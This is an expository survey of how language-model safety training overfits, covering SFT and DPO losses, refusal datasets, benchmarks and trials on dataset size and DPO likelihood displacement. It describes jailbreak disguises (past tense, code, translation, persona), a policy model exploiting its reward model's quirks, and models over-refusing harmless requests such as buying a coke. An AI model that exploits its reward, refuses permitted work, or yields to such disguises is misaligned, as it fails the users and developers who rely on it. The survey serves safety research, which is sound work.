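# Overfitting in the safety training of language models: small datasets and brittle refusals

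## Safety training, held-out prompts and what counts as overfitting

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining does not teach it to refuse requests reliably. Safety training is the later stage in which developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests or redirect them safely. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning on curated safety examples and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, sometimes with rewards written specifically for safety. They also observe that models trained this way reliably refuse bluntly worded harmful requests, because the safety data contain similar ones. Refusals are less reliable when a harmful request is unlike anything in those data.

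### How a model learns to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. Developers assemble prompts, each with an answer they would like the model to give. A prompt might ask how to break into a neighbour's house, and the answer would decline. For each answer the model computes the probability of every token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise those probabilities. Written as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, this is

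$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. SFT only ever presents the good answer. Nothing in it marks a particular bad answer as bad.

Preference training adds that contrast. Each training example is a preference pair, made up of one prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as preferred (here the safe one) and the other as dispreferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built an early and still popular collection of such pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid crowdworkers to converse with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour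 and picked the more harmful reply. These labels only compare the two replies, so the "safe" answer in a raw pair may just be the less harmful of two harmful ones.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model that scores answers as the human judges would, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal, a high reward $r(x,y)$ with a penalty for drift. The model that best meets this goal is already known in closed form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

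$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

in which $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs:

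$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\left[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\right], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "wins") and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ (l for "loses"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy, normally taken after SFT, that the loss uses to measure how far training has moved the model. $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its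 input, $m$, is the reward margin, which measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the safe answer over the unsafe one than the reference model does.

The remaining parameter, $\beta$, is a positive number that the developer chooses. Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, that training then raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 5 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss is about 0.13, so moving further would still reduce the loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same movement gives a margin of 10 and a loss of nearly zero. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, because the loss flattens out after less movement. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*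 (2025) describes this constraint on drift as implicit in the use of the reference model, with no separate penalty term.

This loss depends on a difference, so it can fall while the safe answer becomes less probable, as long as the unsafe answer loses probability faster. It also never reaches zero at any finite margin. Each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows (in the example, from 0.5 to about 0.12, before the factor $\beta$) but stays above zero, so further passes over the same pairs can keep widening margins that are already wide. A large margin on the training pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse harmful prompts it wasn't trained on.

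### Two gaps under one name

Overfitting means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to held-out prompts, which developers keep out of training and use only for testing. What counts as overfitting depends heavily on where the held-out prompts come from.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts it was trained on, 95% of held-out prompts from the same source, and 75% of harmful prompts from a new source with different topics and phrasing. The held-out prompts might be a random tenth of those written by the same crowdworkers under the same instructions. The drop from 98% to 95% is overfitting in the textbook sense, because the two groups of prompts differ only in whether the model saw them in training. The drop from 95% to 75% is a failure to generalise out of distribution, meaning to prompts that differ from the training prompts in source, topic or wording.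 The safety literature calls both drops overfitting.

The standard treatments for the 3-point gap are more examples from the same source, fewer passes over the data, and regularisation (any change to the loss or the training procedure meant to stop a model from fitting peculiarities of its data). These may not do much about the 20-point gap. For example, a developer who collected ten times as many prompts from the same crowdworkers might close the 3-point gap entirely without reducing the 20-point gap.

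Researchers have measured both kinds, though seldom in the same units. Bai and colleagues looked for the textbook kind by splitting their preference data in half at random and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning against one reward model while scoring it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the language model was partly exploiting that reward model's quirks. Larger reward models were more robust. The language model overfit to a reward model rather than to particular prompts, but this result belongs with the small gap because both halves of the data came from one source.

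In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide evidence on the other gap. They trained three open models, stripped of their built-in refusals, with ordinary DPO on a cleaned mixture of two public datasets, holding out about a fifth of the pairs for testing. On the held-out pairs, they measured how often the trained model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one. They also tested the models on harmful prompts from three outside benchmarks and measured the harmful response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. The outside figures below are averages over the three benchmarks.

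| Model after ordinary DPO | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Harmful response rate, outside prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 38.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 83.6% | 10.3% |

Subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake, because ranking two given answers is a different task from writing one. Even so, Yi-1.5-9B came last on the familiar source and did best on the unfamiliar ones, so anyone who had used the same-source test to pick the safest of the three models would have picked wrongly. Three models are very few, and Yi also gave fewer harmful answers than the others before any safety training (about 74%, against 92% for LLaMA and 89% for Qwen), so the reversal may owe as much to the starting point as to the training.

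Kumar and colleagues also checked whether their outside prompts differed from the training prompts. They trained a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from training prompts, using numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three benchmarks, and 0.503 when separating one part of the training data from another. This shows that the prompts differ but not which difference matters, since such a classifier could score well on style alone.

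### The 2023 account: safety training covers less ground

The idea that safety training is narrower than the model it is applied to goes back at least to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the problem "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so the model gains many abilities that safety training never covered. When a request relies on one of these, the model can understand it and carry it out, and no learned refusal stops it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not fix this, and might worsen it, unless safety training also extended to the new domains. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the underlying model.

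Two papers from 2026 restate this as overfitting. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as using relatively limited data and being "prone to overfitting to training-time patterns". In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that safety training still overfits, and they cite the 2023 work for a "critical overfitting issue".

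The restatement goes further than the original evidence supports. Wei and colleagues tested commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, from the outside and had to infer what the safety data contained. Their hypothesis is about coverage, which is separate from memorisation. A model can fail on a topic that its safety data omit without having memorised anything, and it can memorise the wording of examples even when they cover every topic. Missing coverage calls for new kinds of examples, whereas memorisation calls for a different loss, fewer passes over the data or more examples of any kind. "Limited" data also doesn't have to mean few examples. A very large dataset can be narrow and a small one can be broad, so the number of examples alone doesn't show whether coverage is the problem.

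### Three failures called brittleness

Researchers call refusals brittle when a model gives harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts. The invented example above shows this failure, and the harmful response rate measures it.

Researchers also use "overfitting" to describe over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and the model declined to help with obtaining illegal drugs. They attribute such cases to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. Over-refusal has to be measured alongside the harmful response rate, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero but is useless.

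The remaining failure is the loss of refusals in later training. Customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported, from experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that this can weaken refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it to. Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, can be enough to weaken them. This failure doesn't fit neatly into either gap, because the model changes while the prompts can stay the same. A model might pass every held-out test at release and fail the same tests after a week of harmless fine-tuning. Whether to call that overfitting is partly a matter of taste, though a shallowly learned refusal could plausibly cause both this failure and the failures on unfamiliar prompts.

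### The datasets and the tests

Two of the three public collections that supply most of the preference pairs in this line of research are PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons across 19 categories of harm. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts. HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness, while *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports about 160,000 in all. The larger figure probably includes later rounds of collection.

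The *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 safety annotations of question-answer pairs across 14 harm categories, and ranks answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because many pairs were annotated more than once, the dataset has only 99,734 distinct pairs. These use 16,851 distinct prompts, drawn largely from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming data (red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output). For coverage, the number of distinct prompts is arguably the most relevant figure. The annotators agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time, so a model that fitted every one of those preferences would fit a good deal of noise.

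The tests are separate lists of prompts, mostly harmful, with some method of grading the answers. Some of the lists are repetitive and some of the graders unreliable, but these are the ones in common use:

- AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions, which Kumar and colleagues use as one of their three outside benchmarks.
- *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard framework for comparing automated attacks and testing refusals; its first run covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.
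- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests refusals systematically across a taxonomy of unsafe requests.
- HEx-PHI, the Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instruction Benchmark, takes its categories from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their own policies.
- StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), combines forbidden questions that have checkable answers with an automatic grader. The grader's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, ask whether the model refused and then how convincing and how specific its answer was, each on a scale of 1 to 5.
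- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, each a single English sentence that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand.

Whether a high XSTest score is good depends on the paper. Kumar and colleagues report how often a model wrongly refuses the safe prompts, so lower is better. Zhao and colleagues use only the unsafe prompts and report how often the model answers them safely, so higher is better and the score does not measure over-refusal.

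## How many safety examples: trials from 13 to 262,000

Papers that describe safety training as overfitted often attribute this to small safety datasets. Researchers can test this explanation by training the same model on more and more safety examples from one source and counting its harmful answers to prompts from elsewhere. If small size makes refusals brittle, those answers should keep falling as the set grows, and two sets of the same size should work about equally well. In the trials since 2023, harmful answers fall steeply over the first few hundred examples. Beyond that, the content of the examples usually matters more than their number.

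### Thirteen examples, then two thousand

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early case for very small datasets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so later training only has to teach it a style of answering. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree. For these, the researchers wrote answers that refused wholly or partly and explained why.

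Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts. It answered 80% of them safely, but only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. They give no figure for the same model trained without the 13 examples, so it's hard to know what those examples contributed. The paper's slogan, "less is more", fits its results on ordinary helpfulness much better than its results on safety.

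Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varied the number of safety examples. They took 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions, so that a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 also wrote the safe answers, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture for four passes. To guard against textbook overfitting, they followed the standard practice of keeping the version with the lowest loss on validation examples.

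With no safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. A separate scoring model rated the answers less harmful with 100 or more safety examples, and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts, so the improvement extended to unfamiliar prompts. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

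The safety examples also made the model over-refuse. After 2,000 of them, it gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected this happened because the training set had too few examples resembling those prompts. They used at most 2,000 safety examples and did not test jailbreaks, which are rewordings designed to get a harmful request past a model's refusals.

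Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, added results for small numbers of safety examples. They drew from the same pool of safety examples, again added them to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and trained LLaMA 2 7B. One test scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Another measures the rate of harmful responses to the jailbreak prompts in SALAD-Bench, a large public collection. They repeated the random draws ten times. For the last column below, they instead took equal numbers of clear refusals from each category of harm.

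| Safety examples added | Harm score, random choice | Harmful response rate, random choice | Harmful response rate, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

When the examples were chosen at random, the first 250 cut harmful responses by about 44 percentage points, while going from 500 to 1,000 cut them by less than 2. Dataset size therefore matters a good deal at the bottom of the range, where a model trained on 50 safety examples is much less safe than one trained on 250 from the same pool. Pham and colleagues also found, as Bianchi and colleagues had, that over-refusal rose with the number of examples. Some of this may come from mistakes in the pool,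 where one example teaches the model to refuse a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws.

### The same number of examples, chosen differently

Choosing examples with care helped most when there were few of them. At 150 examples, balanced refusals gave a harmful response rate 7 points lower than random choice. Interpolating between the rows suggests that the 150 balanced refusals did about as much as 200 random examples. By 500 the advantage was less than a point, and the confidence intervals overlapped. (The abstract puts the extra data at 0.05%, which looks like a slip, since even 50 examples are 0.25% of 20,000.)

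Unlike the random sets, the balanced sets contain only refusals and spread them across categories. At 150 examples, category balance alone lowered the harmful response rate to 23.4%, and restricting the choice to refusals lowered it to 20.4%. Both changes seem to help, though the estimates are rough with so few examples.

The grammar of the training prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original red-teaming questions and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. A 50-50 mixture did about as well as instructions alone. Both versions covered the same topics, so a shortage of topics can't explain the difference. They caution that their test instructions follow a few set phrasings, which may exaggerate or hide the effect.

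Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied variety more systematically in *TRIDENT*. They used an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model to invent scenarios in 14 categories of harm, then characters who might appear in them, and then harmful requests in each character's voice. They removed requests that a classifier labelled harmless and those too similar to earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe answers. This set, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. To make TRIDENT-Edge, which has 18,773, they disguised the requests with six families of jailbreak, such as putting a request in the past tense, hiding it in computer code or translating it into a less common language. A disguised version replaced the original only if it jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B.

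One study compared TRIDENT-Edge with six existing datasets, cutting every set to 3,000 examples and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on each. One test used AdvBench requests rewritten to suit a persona. Before safety training, 44% of the model's answers received the highest harm rating. After training on 3,000 examples, the share fell to 9% with TRIDENT-Edge, 14% with WildBreak (a set of jailbreaks) and 29% with WildChat (real users' harmful requests). Examples from Anthropic's crowdworkers gave no protection on this test, with 46% of answers receiving the highest harm rating.

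Two details of the design weaken the comparison. The crowdworker set kept its own answers, whereas Wu and colleagues generated the answers for WildBreak and WildChat with the TRIDENT method, so the 46% may reflect poor answers more than poor prompts. Persona rewriting was also one of the six disguises used to build TRIDENT-Edge, so that model had been trained on the type of disguise used in the test. Even so, WildBreak and WildChat had the same number of examples and used the same method to generate answers, yet the model trained on one gave twice as many extremely harmful answers as the model trained on the other.

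Their follow-up experiments changed one kind of variety at a time. In one, they had a model rewrite TRIDENT-Core's requests in simpler vocabulary and kept 3,000 examples. The share of extremely harmful answers on AdvBench was 31% with no safety training, 14% after training on the original requests and 27% after training on the simplified ones. In another, they made two training sets from the same requests, one disguised entirely in the past tense and the other with a mix of disguises. On HarmBench, past-tense training cut extremely harmful answers from 19% to 8%. On the persona-based AdvBench prompts, it raised them slightly, from 44% to 49%, while the mixed set cut them to 9%.

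The range of topics made a smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained one model on requests from only two of the 14 categories and another on all of them. The narrow model did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the rest, but it was still safer across the categories than a model with no safety training. Refusals evidently carry over to new topics to some extent, though at least in these experiments they carried over less well to new disguises.

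### From 2,000 to 262,000

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that dataset size matters. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts and answers in four parts. Two parts are plain requests: 50,050 harmful ones and 50,050 harmless ones that look similar. The other two are 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and the jailbreaks use tactics that the researchers collected from real users' conversations. Slightly more than half of the prompts are harmful.

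They added growing amounts of this data to 150,000 general examples and trained Llama 2 7B on the mix. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful prompts it handled safely and the share of harmless prompts it answered. Just 2,000 safety examples improved the score greatly, but getting above 95% took up to 60,000. That is far more than Bianchi and colleagues' 500 to 1,000, and it suggests that a few hundred refusals are not always enough.

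Yet adding examples of the wrong kind helped little. With no safety data, the model gave harmful answers to 71% of held-out WildJailbreak jailbreaks. Training on tens of thousands of plain requests, both harmful and harmless, lowered that only to 57.5%. Training on jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resembled them lowered it to 2.5%, but that model gave harmful answers to 20.8% of the plain requests in HarmBench, compared with 3.1% for a model trained on all four kinds of prompt. When Jiang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts as safety data, the model refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

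Existing public safety datasets did worse still. Training on several of them together with general examples gave a harmful response rate of 66% on HarmBench, compared with 59.1% for the general examples alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the public answers were poor targets for SFT because human raters had only judged them better than an alternative. As with the crowdworker examples in the TRIDENT experiment, a few examples with good answers may be more useful than many with bad ones.

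A gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts also remained at this scale. The model trained on all four parts, with 200,000 safety examples, gave harmful answers to 1.7% of held-out jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, compared with 71% without safety data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, the rate was 14%, compared with 66% without safety data. After safety training, the rate was therefore still about eight times higher on the outside prompts.

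Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared dataset sizes more directly in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They trained models on the full TRIDENT and WildJailbreak sets and on random subsets of 2,400 examples. They also built their own set of 2,400, called Less is Safer. Their two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on Alpaca and the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, had no safety training. The tests cover six groups of harmful prompts from four benchmarks, and five benchmarks of harmless prompts. The figures below are averages, and higher is better.

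| Training set | Llama: safe on harmful prompts | Llama: harmless prompts answered | Qwen: safe on harmful prompts | Qwen: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.74% | 47.95% | 94.94% | 64.64% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.03% | 50.84% | 97.25% | 59.65% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 96.93% | 52.18% | 95.77% | 64.73% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 97.48% | 49.30% | 96.08% | 62.63% |
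| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.26% | 63.17% | 89.78% | 66.84% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.25% | 71.48% | 89.88% | 71.54% |
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 95.62% | 72.27% | 90.27% | 84.13% |

Training Llama on all of TRIDENT-Edge instead of a random eighth of it raised safety by 0.29 percentage points. Using all of TRIDENT-Core (11 times as many examples as its random subset) raised safety by 0.55 points. Using all of WildJailbreak (109 times as many) raised it by 7 points, mainly on jailbreaks. But with Qwen, the full WildJailbreak set and the random subset gave scores within a tenth of a point of each other.

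Small differences between scores near 100% can hide large proportional differences in harmful responses, though. Qwen's harmful response rate was 5.06% with 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples and 2.75% with all 19,000, a drop of nearly half that came mostly from fewer successful jailbreaks. That drop would matter to a developer whose model receives millions of requests, although the smaller set had already produced most of the total reduction in harmful responses.

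The comparison between datasets suggests that small size may not be the main problem. Both models gave safer answers to harmful prompts after training on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge than after training on all 262,000 from WildJailbreak. The TRIDENT-Edge examples also made Llama refuse about half of the harmless prompts, so part of the safety comes from refusing too readily. TRIDENT contains only harmful prompts, while WildJailbreak also includes harmless ones. Training on more of WildJailbreak made both models answer more harmless prompts, so adding safety data doesn't always increase over-refusal.

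Li and colleagues used the same settings for every set, including two passes over the data, so the 2,400-example sets received 150 training steps and WildJailbreak more than 16,000. A gain from the larger set could come from the extra training rather than the extra examples. They had also tuned the settings on small sets, which may have put the large ones at a disadvantage.

### How Less is Safer chooses its prompts

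As the first step in their selection method, Li and colleagues ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and used an existing sparse autoencoder to record which features each prompt activated on at least one token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons, and others to punctuation or programming syntax.

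To find the features connected with safety, they compared prompts from a safety dataset with ordinary ones from Alpaca. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log \frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log \frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}},$$

where $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ the share of general prompts that do. A positive score marks a feature as safety-related. The formula compares odds, so rare features can score highly. Suppose 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts activate a feature. Its score is about 3.0. A commonplace feature with shares of 60% and 40% scores only 0.8, although the difference in its shares is much larger.

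The prompts come next, one at a time. At each step the method takes the prompt with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|},$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety-related features that prompt $x$ activates and no earlier choice did, and $|x|$ is its length in words. Without the division by length, long prompts would win simply because they activate more features. As an invented example, a 20-word prompt that adds 40 features scores 2, and a 200-word prompt that adds 100 scores 0.5, so the short one goes in first. In TRIDENT-Edge, one of the earliest choices was a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud. The last of the 18,773 prompts in the ranking took 212 words to ask for essentially one thing, a justification for violent protest.

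Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful prompts this way. For the other half of the dataset, they chose 1,200 harmless prompts from a large over-refusal collection and made them look more harmful. A language model rewrites each prompt until a safety classifier flags it. Another language model then judges whether the request is really harmful, and if so, the rewriter tones it down. For example, a request for help with an angry message to a public figure first became a question about tracking an official's private schedule, which the judge rejected as stalking. The next version asked how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval there, and the judge accepted it. A final model then writes an answer that helps with the harmless part and warns about any risk.

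A single experienced safety reviewer checked 200 of these prompts and judged 91% of them to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal.

### What the selection contributed

Less is Safer has the highest combined score on both models, measured as the harmonic mean of its percentages on harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama it scores 82.32, against 64.34 for random TRIDENT-Edge and 79.38 for the whole of WildJailbreak. On Qwen it scores 87.09, and the best rival scores 79.67. It leads because it answers many more harmless prompts. Its safety figures on harmful prompts are not the best, at 95.62% on Llama, which is below both random TRIDENT subsets, and 90.27% on Qwen.

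Half of Less is Safer consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers, and TRIDENT has none. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of how Li and colleagues chose examples from the effect of which kinds they included. They attribute the advantage primarily to the selection method, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. Llama answered 97.91% of harmful test prompts safely when they trained it only on 2,400 selected harmful prompts, and 97.74% when they used 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge prompts. The selected set also led to slightly more over-refusal, so it did worse than the random set on the combined score, at 60.26.

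The random WildJailbreak subset is a fairer comparison because it is the same size and also about half harmless. On Llama, Less is Safer beat it by 13 points on harmful prompts and 9 on harmless ones. On Qwen, the two scored almost the same on harmful prompts but differed by 17 points on harmless ones. The sets still differ in who wrote the prompts and answers, so even these results can't be attributed to selection alone.

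Selection did better in a smaller experiment. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained Llama on each set, with a learning rate a tenth of that in the main comparison. Averaged over the six groups of harmful prompts, the harmful response rate was 13.1% with random selection, 8.9% with the method used for Less is Safer, and 10.9% with that method without its length correction. This fits the finding by Pham and colleagues that careful selection helped most when training data were scarce.

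It is less clear that covering more features was the reason. One of the five methods deliberately covered as few safety-related features as possible, and its harmful response rate was 13.2%, almost the same as random choice. If coverage drove safety, that set should have done noticeably worse than random choice, so its poor result doesn't support coverage as the explanation, although Li and colleagues read it that way. Perhaps the word-by-word method picks prompts that are useful for some other reason, such as being short and direct. No experiment in the paper separates these two explanations.

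The harmless half, by contrast, had clear effects. Trained on it alone, Llama answered 81.89% of harmless test prompts, but only 72.6% of its answers to harmful prompts were safe. About 65% of the answers in that half end with a sentence hoping that the response has been helpful. The model trained on the full set copied this habit in 20% of its safe answers to one benchmark's jailbreaks, while a model trained only on the refusals never did. The copied ending does no harm, but it shows how easily a model picks up phrasing from 1,200 examples.

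### How many are enough

Before settling on their mixture, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 600 to 1,800 TRIDENT-Edge examples and tested it on 2,000 other prompts from that dataset. The harmful response rate was 2.75% with 600 examples, 1% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800. They concluded that the model had learned essentially all it could by 1,000 examples. When trained on 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless examples, the model gave harmful answers to 1.1% of harmful prompts from the training source and refused 1.4% of harmless prompts made the same way as those in training.

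On outside benchmarks, a model trained on the finished dataset gave harmful answers to 4.4% of harmful prompts and refused 27.7% of harmless ones. The same-source tests used different graders, and the models may have been trained with different settings, but that seems unlikely to explain the rise in refusals from 1.4% to 27.7%. A developer who watched only the same-source tests would have seen the curve flatten and stopped adding examples, since more from the same process could improve those results by at most 1.4 points.

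This helps explain why the trials disagree so widely about how many examples are enough. Bianchi and colleagues tested mostly plain requests and looked for a substantial drop in harm. Jiang and colleagues wanted over 95% on a measure that also covered jailbreaks and over-refusal, from a model that was also learning from 150,000 general examples. A thousand examples can be plenty for the first goal and far too few for the second. Jiang and colleagues also drew from a very diverse pool, so increasing the number of examples to 60,000 made the prompts more varied, and their experiment does not separate the effect of number from that of variety.

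Small dataset size is a good explanation for brittle refusals in a model trained on 50 or 100 safety examples, but a poor one for a model trained on several thousand, unless more examples would add something new, such as other disguises, other phrasings or harmless requests that look harmful. All these trials used SFT, so they don't show how many preference pairs DPO needs, or whether repeating a small set of data does more damage in DPO than in SFT.

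## Preference training that made models refuse less

The DPO loss can fall while the safe answer becomes less likely, as long as the unsafe answer loses probability faster. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the safe answer by 5 and that of the unsafe one by 55. Multiplying the difference of 50 by $\beta$ gives a margin of 5, so the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.007. The loss is now close to zero, but the safe answer is about 150 times less likely than before training. The loss would be exactly the same if training had raised the safe answer's log-probability by 5 and lowered the unsafe one's by 45.

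The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so any probability these two answers lose must go to other answers, and the training loss has no term for those. If the safe answer was "I can't help with that", the probability might move to "Sorry, I can't assist", which would do no harm. It might also move to harmful instructions that differ from those in the pair.

### Fewer refusals on the training prompts

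Several groups had already reported that preferred answers often lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the first full account of why this happens and how it can make models refuse less. They call it likelihood displacement, which is benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic when they are much worse.

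In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, kept 15% for testing, and sampled two answers to each prompt from the model being trained. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ for one pass over roughly 370 training pairs, which is about a dozen updates at 32 pairs per step.

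After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma initially refused to list steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO.

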